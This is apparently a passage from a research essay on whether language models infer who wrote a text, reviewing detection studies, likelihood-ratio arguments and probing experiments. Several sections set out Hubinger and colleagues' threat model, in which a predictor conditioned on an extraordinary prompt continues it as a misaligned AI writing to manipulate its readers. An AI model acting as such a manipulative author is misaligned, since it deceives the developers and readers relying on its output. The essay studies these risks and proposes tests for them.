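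Self-recognition tests add a further difficulty, because the model must also know something about itself. In *Know Thyself?*, ten models from 2025 each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Each model then judged whether it had written each of the texts. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, but the models averaged 82% on the shorter texts and 72% on the longer ones. Longer texts should make the task easier, if anything, so the scores probably fell because of a change in how readily the models answered "yes". One model scored 11% on the longer texts, close to the 10% that always answering "yes" would have scored.

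When the models had to choose the writer from a list of all ten, they were right just over 10% of the time, about the same as guessing. Between 94% and 98% of their choices were GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. The models' reasoning may explain some of the failures. In one case, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" to avoid claiming authorship without being certain. In another, it ruled out its own name because "gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real". Even a model that recognised its own style perfectly would give the wrong answer if it reasoned this way.

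Barkhordar and Thapa suggest a check that can distinguish wrong labels from a lack of information. A judge sees two programs by different models and is asked which one the first model wrote, and later which one the second model wrote. A judge that guesses will pick different programs for the two questions only half the time. A judge that can tell the styles apart but swaps the models' names will usually pick different programs and get both answers wrong. Accuracy below 50% can therefore be evidence that the judge distinguishes the two authors.

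### What the strongest models can do

Desai and colleagues tested 72 models that 13 companies released between July 2024 and November 2026. They collected 37,575 documents, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews, from 24 public datasets. They ran ten models on all the documents and the others on a sample of 860. Each model judged a document's ideas and prose separately, without labelled examples.

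| Model | Who wrote the prose | Who had the ideas | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026, downloadable weights) | 83% | 79% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

These accuracies come from the sample and give equal weight to the four combinations of human or AI ideas and human or AI prose. The strongest models are no longer weak detectors. With a plain prompt, they match specialised detectors on a single text.

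Memorised test documents probably don't explain the accuracy, which was at most 3.4% lower on 200 stories that appeared after the models' training data ended than on the other fiction. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram, which supplied credits for the research, but the main accuracy figures use the datasets' own labels rather than Pangram's classifications.

These results are compatible with *Know Thyself?* because the two studies tested different abilities. Recognising AI prose requires only a general idea of its style, and recent models' training data includes a great deal of it. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of web text in August 2026, counting only pages that passed a quality filter. Naming the exact model requires examples of that model's writing, which can hardly exist in its own pretraining data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half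 of the texts by three models released before mid-2025. Fable 5.2 did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

So a model's low score at identifying which model wrote a text is weak evidence about whether it can tell that an AI wrote that same text. Performance also varies with the company whose model wrote the text. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon all attributed nearly every text by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Anthropic's Claude. Desai and colleagues found some of Claude's characteristic habits in Kimi K3's writing and suggest that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's outputs. If the two models do write alike, some of these errors were unavoidable.

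### Reading authorship from the predictor's probabilities

A researcher can avoid the question altogether by running the predictor on the same text under different assumptions about the author. The text 110 has a probability of 0.128 if Ann is writing and 0.032 if Bob is, so the odds on Ann are 4 to 1, and the model never had to answer "Ann" or "Bob". For humans and AIs, the corresponding score is

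$$s(x)=\log\frac{P_A(x)}{P_H(x)},$$

which *Who Wrote This?* identifies as the ideal evidence score. An ideal observer with equal priors answers "AI" whenever it is above zero.

It is difficult to make a real model predict text as if a particular author wrote it. Putting "written by an AI" before the text works only if the model associates that phrase with how AIs write, and GPT-4's results suggest that an older model may not. Giving the model a sample of the author's own writing is more reliable.

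Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) built a method on this idea in *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*. To test whether a candidate wrote a text, they have a model produce neutral-style versions of that text and of one the candidate is known to have written. They then give a second model both versions of the candidate's text, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and measure the probability it assigns to the disputed text's original wording. The neutral version supplies the content, so a higher probability should mean that the candidate's style helped predict the wording. They attribute the text to the candidate whose samples raise this probability most.

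The method needs no training on labelled authors, and it works better with larger models.

| Collection of texts | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Best specialised style model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, 2012 | 44% | 71% | 57% |
| Fan fiction, 2018 | 52% | 70% | 63% |
| Fan fiction, 2019 | 72% | 89% | 76% |
| Company emails, 2011 | 23% | 21% | 18% |

Each figure is the share of texts attributed to the right author. The method also did much better than directly asking models of similar size whether two texts have the same author. Miralles-González and colleagues think larger models did no better on the emails because that collection is noisy.

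This evidence is more relevant to the argument about author modelling than an answer to a question, because the score is itself a set of next-token predictions, and those predictions improve when the model has read something by the same writer. The behavioural claim requires this kind of effect. But the effect does not show that the model infers an author, since copying the example's style would produce the same improvement. The neutral rewriting may also retain some of the author's content or phrasing.

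The probability of a text under one assumption about its author is much less informative than the ratio of its probabilities under two. *Who Wrote This?* recounts a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written, largely because language models found them easy to predict. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%. This change made the essays less predictable, even though more of their text was now AI-written. A simple text is probable whoever writes it, and only a comparison between authors removes that effect.

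*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) compares a text's average log loss under a model with the expected loss on the model's own output. For Ann's model, the expected loss on Ann's texts is 0.72 bits a token, while the average on Bob's texts is 1.92. A string of only 1s would average 0.32, which is also far from 0.72. The paper proves that false alarms and misses both fall exponentially with the length of the text if the other source is sufficiently different. The proof covers texts in which each token depends on everything before it, as in real language models. However, an outside program makes the comparison, so a successful test shows only that the model's probabilities contain evidence of who wrote the text, not that the model uses that evidence when asked about the author.

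### Claims of authorship and surprise

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found signs that a model's answers draw on such a comparison. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles while playing each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. Then, in its ordinary role as an assistant, the model judged whether it had written each summary. On average, it put the probability that it had at 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's.

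These claims tracked the model's entropy, which is its expected surprise at the next token. The study measured entropy while the model read each summary as the assistant and again as the character who had written it. The larger the gap between the two, the less often the assistant claimed the summaries, with a correlation of −0.81 across the 22 characters. When the judge was a distinctive character, such as the pirate, the best predictor of its claims was how much lower the entropy was when the model read as that character than as the assistant.

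The study interprets this as an approximate likelihood ratio, in which the model compares "I wrote this" with a standard alternative, the assistant. The interpretation is plausible but rests mainly on correlations. Low surprise alone cannot explain the answers, because the model assigned high probability to famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence and still answered that it had not written them.

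Pushing the model's early activations towards low entropy made it label almost every summary as its own, including those written by humans, and pushing them towards high entropy made it label almost none as its own. Its answers for human summaries and for its own shifted together, so the push acted more like a change of threshold than a change in its ability to tell them apart. This happened only when the push was applied to the words before the summary. When it was applied to the summary itself, a strong push in either direction made the model label its own summaries as not its own. Surprise therefore seems to influence the answer, but not through a simple reading of how predictable each word was.

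If a model's answer depends partly on its own predictions, a low detection score could sometimes indicate a weakness in those predictions. But in Asvin G. and Lindsey's experiment with the opening words of a reply, the answer did not depend on the surprise signal, so we cannot assume such dependence for every question about authorship.

### High scores without use in prediction

It is equally risky to infer from a high score that a model uses author information when it continues a text. In the earlier example, humans and AIs write 1 with probabilities 0.50 and 0.51 respectively. A model could count the 1s in 10,000 tokens and identify the type of author correctly 84% of the time, yet predict 1 with probability 0.505 at every token. Its loss over the whole text would be only about a quarter of a bit higher than that of a predictor that inferred the author. Pretraining would hardly penalise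 this, and later training on labelled examples could teach the model to identify authors well without changing its predictions. With Ann and Bob, ignoring the author adds about 277 bits of loss over 1,000 tokens, so pretraining would strongly discourage a model from identifying the author without using that information in its predictions.

The strongest models also do some of the work of identifying a writer after they have read the text. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to name the writers of Reddit comments. Its accuracy rose from 8% at low reasoning effort to 38% at maximum effort for accounts it rated a little familiar, but only from 88% to 89% for accounts it rated very familiar. A predictor that goes straight from the text to the next token cannot reason in this way, so the 38% overstates how much the writer's identity could affect its continuation.

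A high score can come from a flaw in the prompt. In an early version of Barkhordar and Thapa's experiment, the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as their programs. Most models scored between 86% and 99%, but the order of the names alone could explain those scores.

Desai and colleagues have one result that connects recognition with writing. They gave Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and asked it to write two comments in the style of each. They then asked Opus 5.5 who had written each comment, without giving it the username.

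| How Opus 5.5 had rated and recognised the account | Accounts | Named from at least one imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 45% |
| Familiar, but not identified | 219 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar, but identified | 31 | 16% |
| Unfamiliar, and not identified | 149 | 0% |

So the knowledge that helps Opus 5.5 recognise a writer is also available when it writes. But the prompt supplied the username, and the same model judged the imitations. The experiment supports the claim that Opus 5.5 can write suitable text when told who the author is, but it does not show that the model infers the author of an unsigned text and continues it accordingly.

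### When a low score would be evidence

A low score would count against author modelling only if another judge, such as a trained classifier or a stronger model, is known to do well on the same texts, at the same length, and on the same distinction between authors. Otherwise, the texts may not contain enough information for any judge to do better.

The score must also stay low when researchers elicit it in different ways. They could vary the wording, measure graded preferences instead of one-word answers, add labelled examples, and compare the text's probability under different assumed authors. These methods can fail for different reasons. Labelled examples help if the model has not learned what "AI" writing looks like. Comparing probabilities works even if the model would refuse to label its own text as its own.

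The most direct test is to change the evidence about the author and see whether the model's predictions change. If Ann and Bob again differ in both spelling and quotation marks, one British spelling should raise the probability of Ann's quotation marks from 0.50 to 0.68. If an experimenter changes only the spelling and the prediction stays at 0.50, the model is not using that evidence. The experimenter can read the probabilities without asking the model a question or sampling text. But the expected change must be large enough to distinguish from ordinary errors in the model's predictions. In the 0.50 and 0.51 example, even complete certainty about the author would move the prediction by only 0.005.

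*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* includes a small test in which a model's predictions changed as it read more of an answer. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered a question as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. It then predicted the same answers token by token under a prompt that described it as a helpful assistant. Over the first 20 tokens, its average surprisal was two to three times as high as with the original role. By 80 tokens, the gap had narrowed considerably. The model's predictions had adapted to the speaker, but adapting only to the speaker's vocabulary would produce much the same result.

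If a model failed all these tests, that would be good evidence against the behavioural claim for that model, those texts and that distinction between authors. It would also count against an explicit author variable, which by definition affects predictions. Even then, a probe might find author information in the activations. The well-known low scores do not meet these conditions.

| Low score | Does another judge do well? | Do other methods raise the score? | Do continuations respond to the author? |
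|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in the test by n8programs | Yes, later models | Yes, to 85% with examples | Not tested |
| Ten models in *Know Thyself?* | Not established | No, a hint about the candidates made little difference | Not tested |
| Code authorship in Barkhordar and Thapa | Yes, a trained classifier | Mainly where length or documentation gave the answer away | Not tested |
| German texts in Laubrock | Yes, word frequencies | Partly, with examples | Not tested |

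## What a detection score says about a predictor conditioned on unusual text

Most of the texts in these tests are everyday writing, such as essays, news stories and chat messages, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about texts that people hardly ever write. Suppose a developer gives a predictor the opening of a report, dated one year from now, that presents a full solution to the problem of making powerful AI systems safe. Human researchers are very unlikely to finish such a report within a year, so the predictor has to assign probability to other explanations. One is that an AI wrote it, and Hubinger and colleagues worry most that a misaligned AI wrote it to manipulate its readers.

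Hubinger and colleagues argue that the training data need not contain any such AI. The predictor only has to assign some probability to its existence, and that probability rises when the text is something humans would struggle to produce. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. They compare it to a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a hostile superintelligence would do. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise, even though the researcher is only human.

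### Strong evidence and weak average scores

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in the form of odds. For a text $x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{AI}\mid x)}{P(\text{human}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{AI})}{P(x\mid\text{human})}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the text is if an AI wrote it than if a human did. Suppose 1% of comparable documents have an AI author, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If the likelihood ratio is 10,000, the posterior odds are 10,000 to 99, and the probability of an AI author is about 99%.

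| Prior probability of an AI author | Posterior if the ratio is 1.2 | Posterior if the ratio is 100 | Posterior if the ratio is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 50% | 99% |
| 31% | 35% | 98% | 99.98% |

A faint difference in style might give a ratio of 1.2. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI's share of web text is 31%.

Similarly, in the chess example, the same exceptionally strong game points to human players in 1990 and to a machine in 2022. To tell which, a predictor has to recognise strong play and use the date, but it doesn't need a general model of how machines play. It might score 50% on a test of ordinary games between club players and programs set to club strength, and still be right about the exceptional game.

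Even an ideal observer can score near chance overall and still be nearly certain whether an AI or a human wrote a rare text. Suppose AIs produce an extraordinary report once in 1,000 texts and humans once in 10 million, and that they otherwise write alike. The total variation distance between them is about 0.001, so no judge can exceed 50.05% accuracy on an even mix of their texts. But an AI is 10,000 times as likely as a human to produce an extraordinary report, so one found in that mix almost certainly came from an AI. A detection score averaged over ordinary texts therefore doesn't limit what a predictor can infer from a rare one.

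Much of the evidence may also be unrelated to prose style. A predictor can use the date, the publisher and the claimed achievement. If these clues are independent given the author, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ratios of 1.2 from style, 40 from the date and 250 from the achievement give a combined ratio of 12,000. Without style, the combined ratio is still 10,000 and the posterior is still 99%.

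A capable misaligned AI might leave no trace in the style of a text. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a superintelligent AI could make the world match whatever text the developer chose, so the probability of the text given such an AI is close to 1. If the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI already existing, and 1 in a million to humans producing the text unaided, the odds are about 100 to 1 that the AI is behind it. Developers could add news to the prompt that makes future AIs less likely, such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, but this would not lower the probability that one already exists. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too strong, because the AI would not know exactly which texts developers were going to use.

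One suggestion is to use less ambitious prompts. A developer could try a series of increasingly unlikely prompts and stop when the output no longer improves. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes an AI author more probable without producing better work.

### When a predictor reads its own output

In the GPT-3.5 sample that ended by naming "an AI writer", the model had written almost all of the essay itself, so its prediction of the author was based mostly on its own output. Hubinger and colleagues infer that, by the end, the model gave most of its probability to an AI author. Besides their caveats about instruction training and the position of the byline, they report that they could reproduce the sample on the same day but got different text later, although the model was set to choose its most likely token every time.

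That setting may matter. If a predictor instead samples each token with the probability it assigns, reading its own output does not make it more confident of any particular author on average:

$$\sum_{x}P(x\mid x_{1:t})\,P(a\mid x_{1:t},x)=P(a\mid x_{1:t}).$$

In the example of Ann and Bob, the posterior for Ann is 0.8 after a single 1. The predictor writes another 1 with probability 0.68, which raises the posterior to 0.94, or a 0 with probability 0.32, which lowers it to 0.5. The expected posterior is still 0.8. If the predictor always writes the most likely token, it produces only 1s, and the posterior for Ann rises towards certainty even though neither Ann nor Bob has written anything more. A model that has learned to associate predictable prose with AI could drift towards an AI author in the same way. Fine-tuning could also cause this drift if it changes what a model writes more than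 what it infers from reading.

Hubinger and colleagues call the general issue a "generator-discriminator problem". A predictor that is better at telling real text from its own than at producing realistic text may recognise its own output and start predicting itself, or AIs in general. If it is better at producing realistic text, it will not recognise its output as its own. They expect discrimination to be easier because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a computer can check a proposed pair of factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, almost instantly, but nobody has published the factors. They allow that producing may be easier than checking for some kinds of problem.

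Low detection scores are some evidence against this expectation for ordinary prose, unless the failure is at readout. They are little evidence about the RSA example, because a document with the right factors would be extraordinary whatever its style. But a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may be unable to check the factors by multiplying two 300-digit numbers as it reads. It might instead rely on a statement in the document that a computer had checked them.

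Detection scores matter more directly for one remedy that Hubinger and colleagues consider. Developers could train a separate model to distinguish real documents from invented prompts, and use only the prompts it classifies as real. This works only if the separate model is at least as good at the task as the predictor, because a worse one will let through invented prompts that the predictor can distinguish from real documents.

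### Why the inference might fail or do no harm

The 99% figure assumes that the predictor weighs the evidence correctly. A model that misweighs ordinary cues may also misweigh unusual ones, making its probability of an AI author too low or too high. If the true ratio is 10,000 but the model's probabilities imply a ratio of 10, it will assign only a 9% probability to an AI author. If a human-written report is no more typical of AIs than of humans but the model treats it as 1,000 times more typical of AIs, it will assign a 91% probability to an AI author.

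Training does little to correct such errors. With prior odds of 1 to 99 and the frequencies above, about one text in 100,000 is an extraordinary report. If an AI and a human would always continue such a report differently, and a predictor left the probability of an AI author at 1% when it should be 99%, its loss would be about 6.5 bits higher on each report. Averaged over all texts, that is less than 0.0001 bits. What a model infers from such a report therefore depends mostly on how it generalises from more common texts.

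Hubinger and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 generalised erratically from dates when asked whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article with a later date, which fits with treating text from the future as fiction. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted an article about midterm election results dated to years without midterms, and one about snow in New York dated July. The model was answering a question, so readout may have caused some of these errors. Readout may also explain part of Laubrock's finding that models misuse a stated share of AI texts.

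The choice between a human and an AI also leaves out the possibility that the text is fiction or a joke. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would make a good title for an April Fools' post. If human jokes of this kind are ten times as common as genuine extraordinary reports by AIs, the probability of a genuine AI report falls from 99% to 9%, and the most likely continuation is the rest of the joke. A detection test would count the joke as human and give the model full credit for saying so, but the developer would still not get a human researcher's work.

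Real models respond to such differences. When Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a research organisation as the source, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution.

A predictor may also treat its input as a prompt, since its training data probably contain prompts that people have given to other models. It might then write more of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues consider mistakes about fiction and prompts unlikely to be catastrophic. They think more evidence in the prompt, such as news coverage of the report, should settle whether a text is fiction. They expect developers to fix the mistake about prompts anyway, because a model that makes it is not very useful.

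Finally, a belief about the author is harmless if it never changes the continuation. If the probability of an AI author rises by $\Delta$, the probability of a next token $y$ changes by

$$\Delta\,\big[P(y\mid\text{AI},x)-P(y\mid\text{human},x)\big].$$

Attributing a prompt to an AI instead of a human does not change the predicted continuation if both would write the same thing. The continuation could also change without becoming dangerous, because an AI author could be aligned. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding to the prompt evidence that AI developers have adopted safer methods, which should make an aligned author more likely. Even a high score at telling AI text from human text would not show whether a model expects an aligned or a misaligned AI author.

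### Reading the model's inference from a tag

Hubinger and colleagues describe a way to measure what a predictor infers about a text's source without asking it a question in words. During training, developers would insert each document's web address and date at a random point in its text, between special markers. The model would learn to predict this information after the opening marker. A researcher could then add that marker to any text and read the probabilities the model assigns to different addresses and dates. If developers could identify and tag AI-written documents in the training data, the same method would give the model's probability that an AI wrote the text.

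*Beyond URLs* tested a similar idea. Its 1.5-billion-parameter models learned to predict information placed after each text. When prompted with the opening marker, one of them predicted a text's two-digit score for educational quality very accurately. Training with web addresses, placed before or after the text, also made it easier for a small classifier to use the model's activations to tell 13 *Guardian* writers apart. But learning to predict the quality score barely changed the model's average on nine benchmarks, which was 46.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary training. Predicting a tag accurately therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses the information elsewhere.

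Putting labels before the text can weaken the inference that researchers want to measure. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained transformers on an artificial language with 32 possible grammars. For some models, half of the training texts began with up to five labels that narrowed down the grammar. On new texts without labels, these models had about the same average loss as a model trained without labels, but they did worse on short prompts.

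| Tokens in the prompt | Grammatical completions, trained without labels | Grammatical completions, trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |

Probes showed the same pattern. After five tokens, they could hardly identify the grammar in the models trained with three or five labels, but the gap had largely closed by 50 tokens. A model that is often given the source in advance benefits less from learning to infer it from the opening words. Placing tags after the text, as in *Beyond URLs*, or at random points would test inference better.

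The tags also have to be accurate. If developers labeled only half of the AI texts, an exact predictor would never give the AI tag a probability above 50%, even when the text left no doubt that an AI wrote it. Labels from an automatic detector might be least reliable on extraordinary texts, because these least resemble the detector's training examples.

With accurate tags, a researcher could check whether the inference affects the continuation. Suppose a phrase has a probability of 0.6 when the researcher adds an AI tag to the text, 0.1 with a human tag, and 0.55 with no tag. The untagged prediction is what one would expect from a model that assigns 90% probability to an AI author, since $(0.55-0.1)/(0.6-0.1)=0.9$. If the model also gives the AI tag a probability of 90%, the two estimates agree. If the untagged probability is instead 0.12, the implied estimate is only 4%, and a high probability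 on the AI tag would be little help in predicting what the model will write.

### Changing only the evidence about the source

Researchers can also give a model two prompts that differ only in evidence about the source and compare the continuations. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports that a model trained on documents preceded by their web addresses can be steered by adding a suitable address to the prompt, even an invented one. Tests with scrambled addresses helped to show that the addresses mainly group documents from the same source.

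In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) measured this kind of effect with matched pairs. They trained models on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent at the start. They asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?" under two different countries, and a model passed if it preferred the right answer for each. All the models in the comparison received the country and continent with the question.

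| Model size | Passed, trained without source information | Passed, trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.4% | 24.1% |

Training with source information helped, and model size helped much more. The best model failed on three quarters of the pairs even though the prompt named the country. It may not have known some of the answers, but small models evidently often fail to use information about a source when it is in the prompt.

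Information about a writer or player can also have a very large effect on predictions. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human chess moves from the position and the players' ratings. They collected more than a million positions in which raising the rating alone changed the predicted move from a blunder to the best one. On these positions, Maia-2 predicted the best move 14% of the time for players rated below 1200 and 89% for those rated 1800–1999.

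The model encoded the position about equally well at every rating. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate on average, and accuracy on a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across ratings. Retraining only the output layer raised the 14% to 83%. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the rating mattered, so the effect is not typical of all positions. Maia-2 also received the rating as a separate input, so it didn't have to infer it. But the result shows that changing the estimate of who is playing can greatly change a prediction even if everything else stays the same. It suggests that detection scores may also be low because the predictor is predicting an unskilled judge's answers.

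A simple test of the worry about AI authors would give the model the same extraordinary opening with two dates, 1990 and 2026. The date also affects other parts of a continuation, such as the technology it mentions and the works it cites, so researchers would need to measure words that depend on whether an AI or a human is writing but not on the year. They would also need an ordinary opening with the same two dates as a control. If only the extraordinary opening led to more AI-like wording when dated 2026, the model would be using the achievement as evidence about its author.

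Hubinger and colleagues propose a related test. A model sees an expert and an amateur demonstration of a task and predicts whether a human or an AI produced each. One could then check whether the model attributes expert work to AIs mainly on tasks where AIs outperform humans. This would test the reasoning in the chess example, but it relies on the model's answers, so it has the usual readout problem.

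### Editing the author and watching the continuation

A more direct test would change the model's internal estimate of the author without changing the text. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, did something close to this with chess players' skill. Karvonen trained transformers to predict the next character in the move records of 16 million human games, without showing them the players' ratings. In the larger model, a linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% in an untrained network.

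Karvonen then derived a direction for skill from the model's activations and added or subtracted it while the model played against a weak version of the chess engine Stockfish.

| Start of the game | Games won, no change | Games won, skill added | Games won, skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the model takes random opening moves as a sign of weak players and therefore predicts weak play. If so, the unusual text changed the inferred author, which in turn changed the continuation. This is the mechanism that Hubinger and colleagues fear. Adding the skill direction improves play much more after random moves, which fits this explanation. But strange positions are also harder to play, and the direction might improve play without representing an estimate of the player.

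The same model shows that a variable can be influential even when a probe's average score is modest. When Karvonen trained a probe to predict a player's exact rating, its average error was 150 points, not much better than the 215 points for an untrained network. Most of the players had similar ratings, so the probe had little to distinguish, but the skill direction still had a large effect on play.

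Studies that intervene on authorship in language models have mostly measured the effect on answers. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the chat version of Llama 3 8B linked to claims of self-authorship. Removing it reduced these claims by 50–60%. Adding it while the model wrote freely shifted the text towards topics related to the model itself. This affected a continuation, but writing about oneself is different from continuing a report as an AI author would. Laubrock moved activations along a direction separating AI from human texts, but only at the last position of the question, and measured only the change in the answer.

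Researchers could test whether a base model gives weight to an AI author when it continues an extraordinary opening. They would first find a direction in the model's activations that separates AI from human authors on ordinary texts. As the model processes the opening, they would push its activations towards "human" at every position, because a transformer can infer the author again from any position left unchanged. If the model had learned accurate author tags in training, adding a human tag to the same opening would show how the continuation should change. If the push changed the continuation in the same way, and random pushes of equal size did not, the model had been giving weight to an AI author, regardless of its answer when asked who wrote the text.
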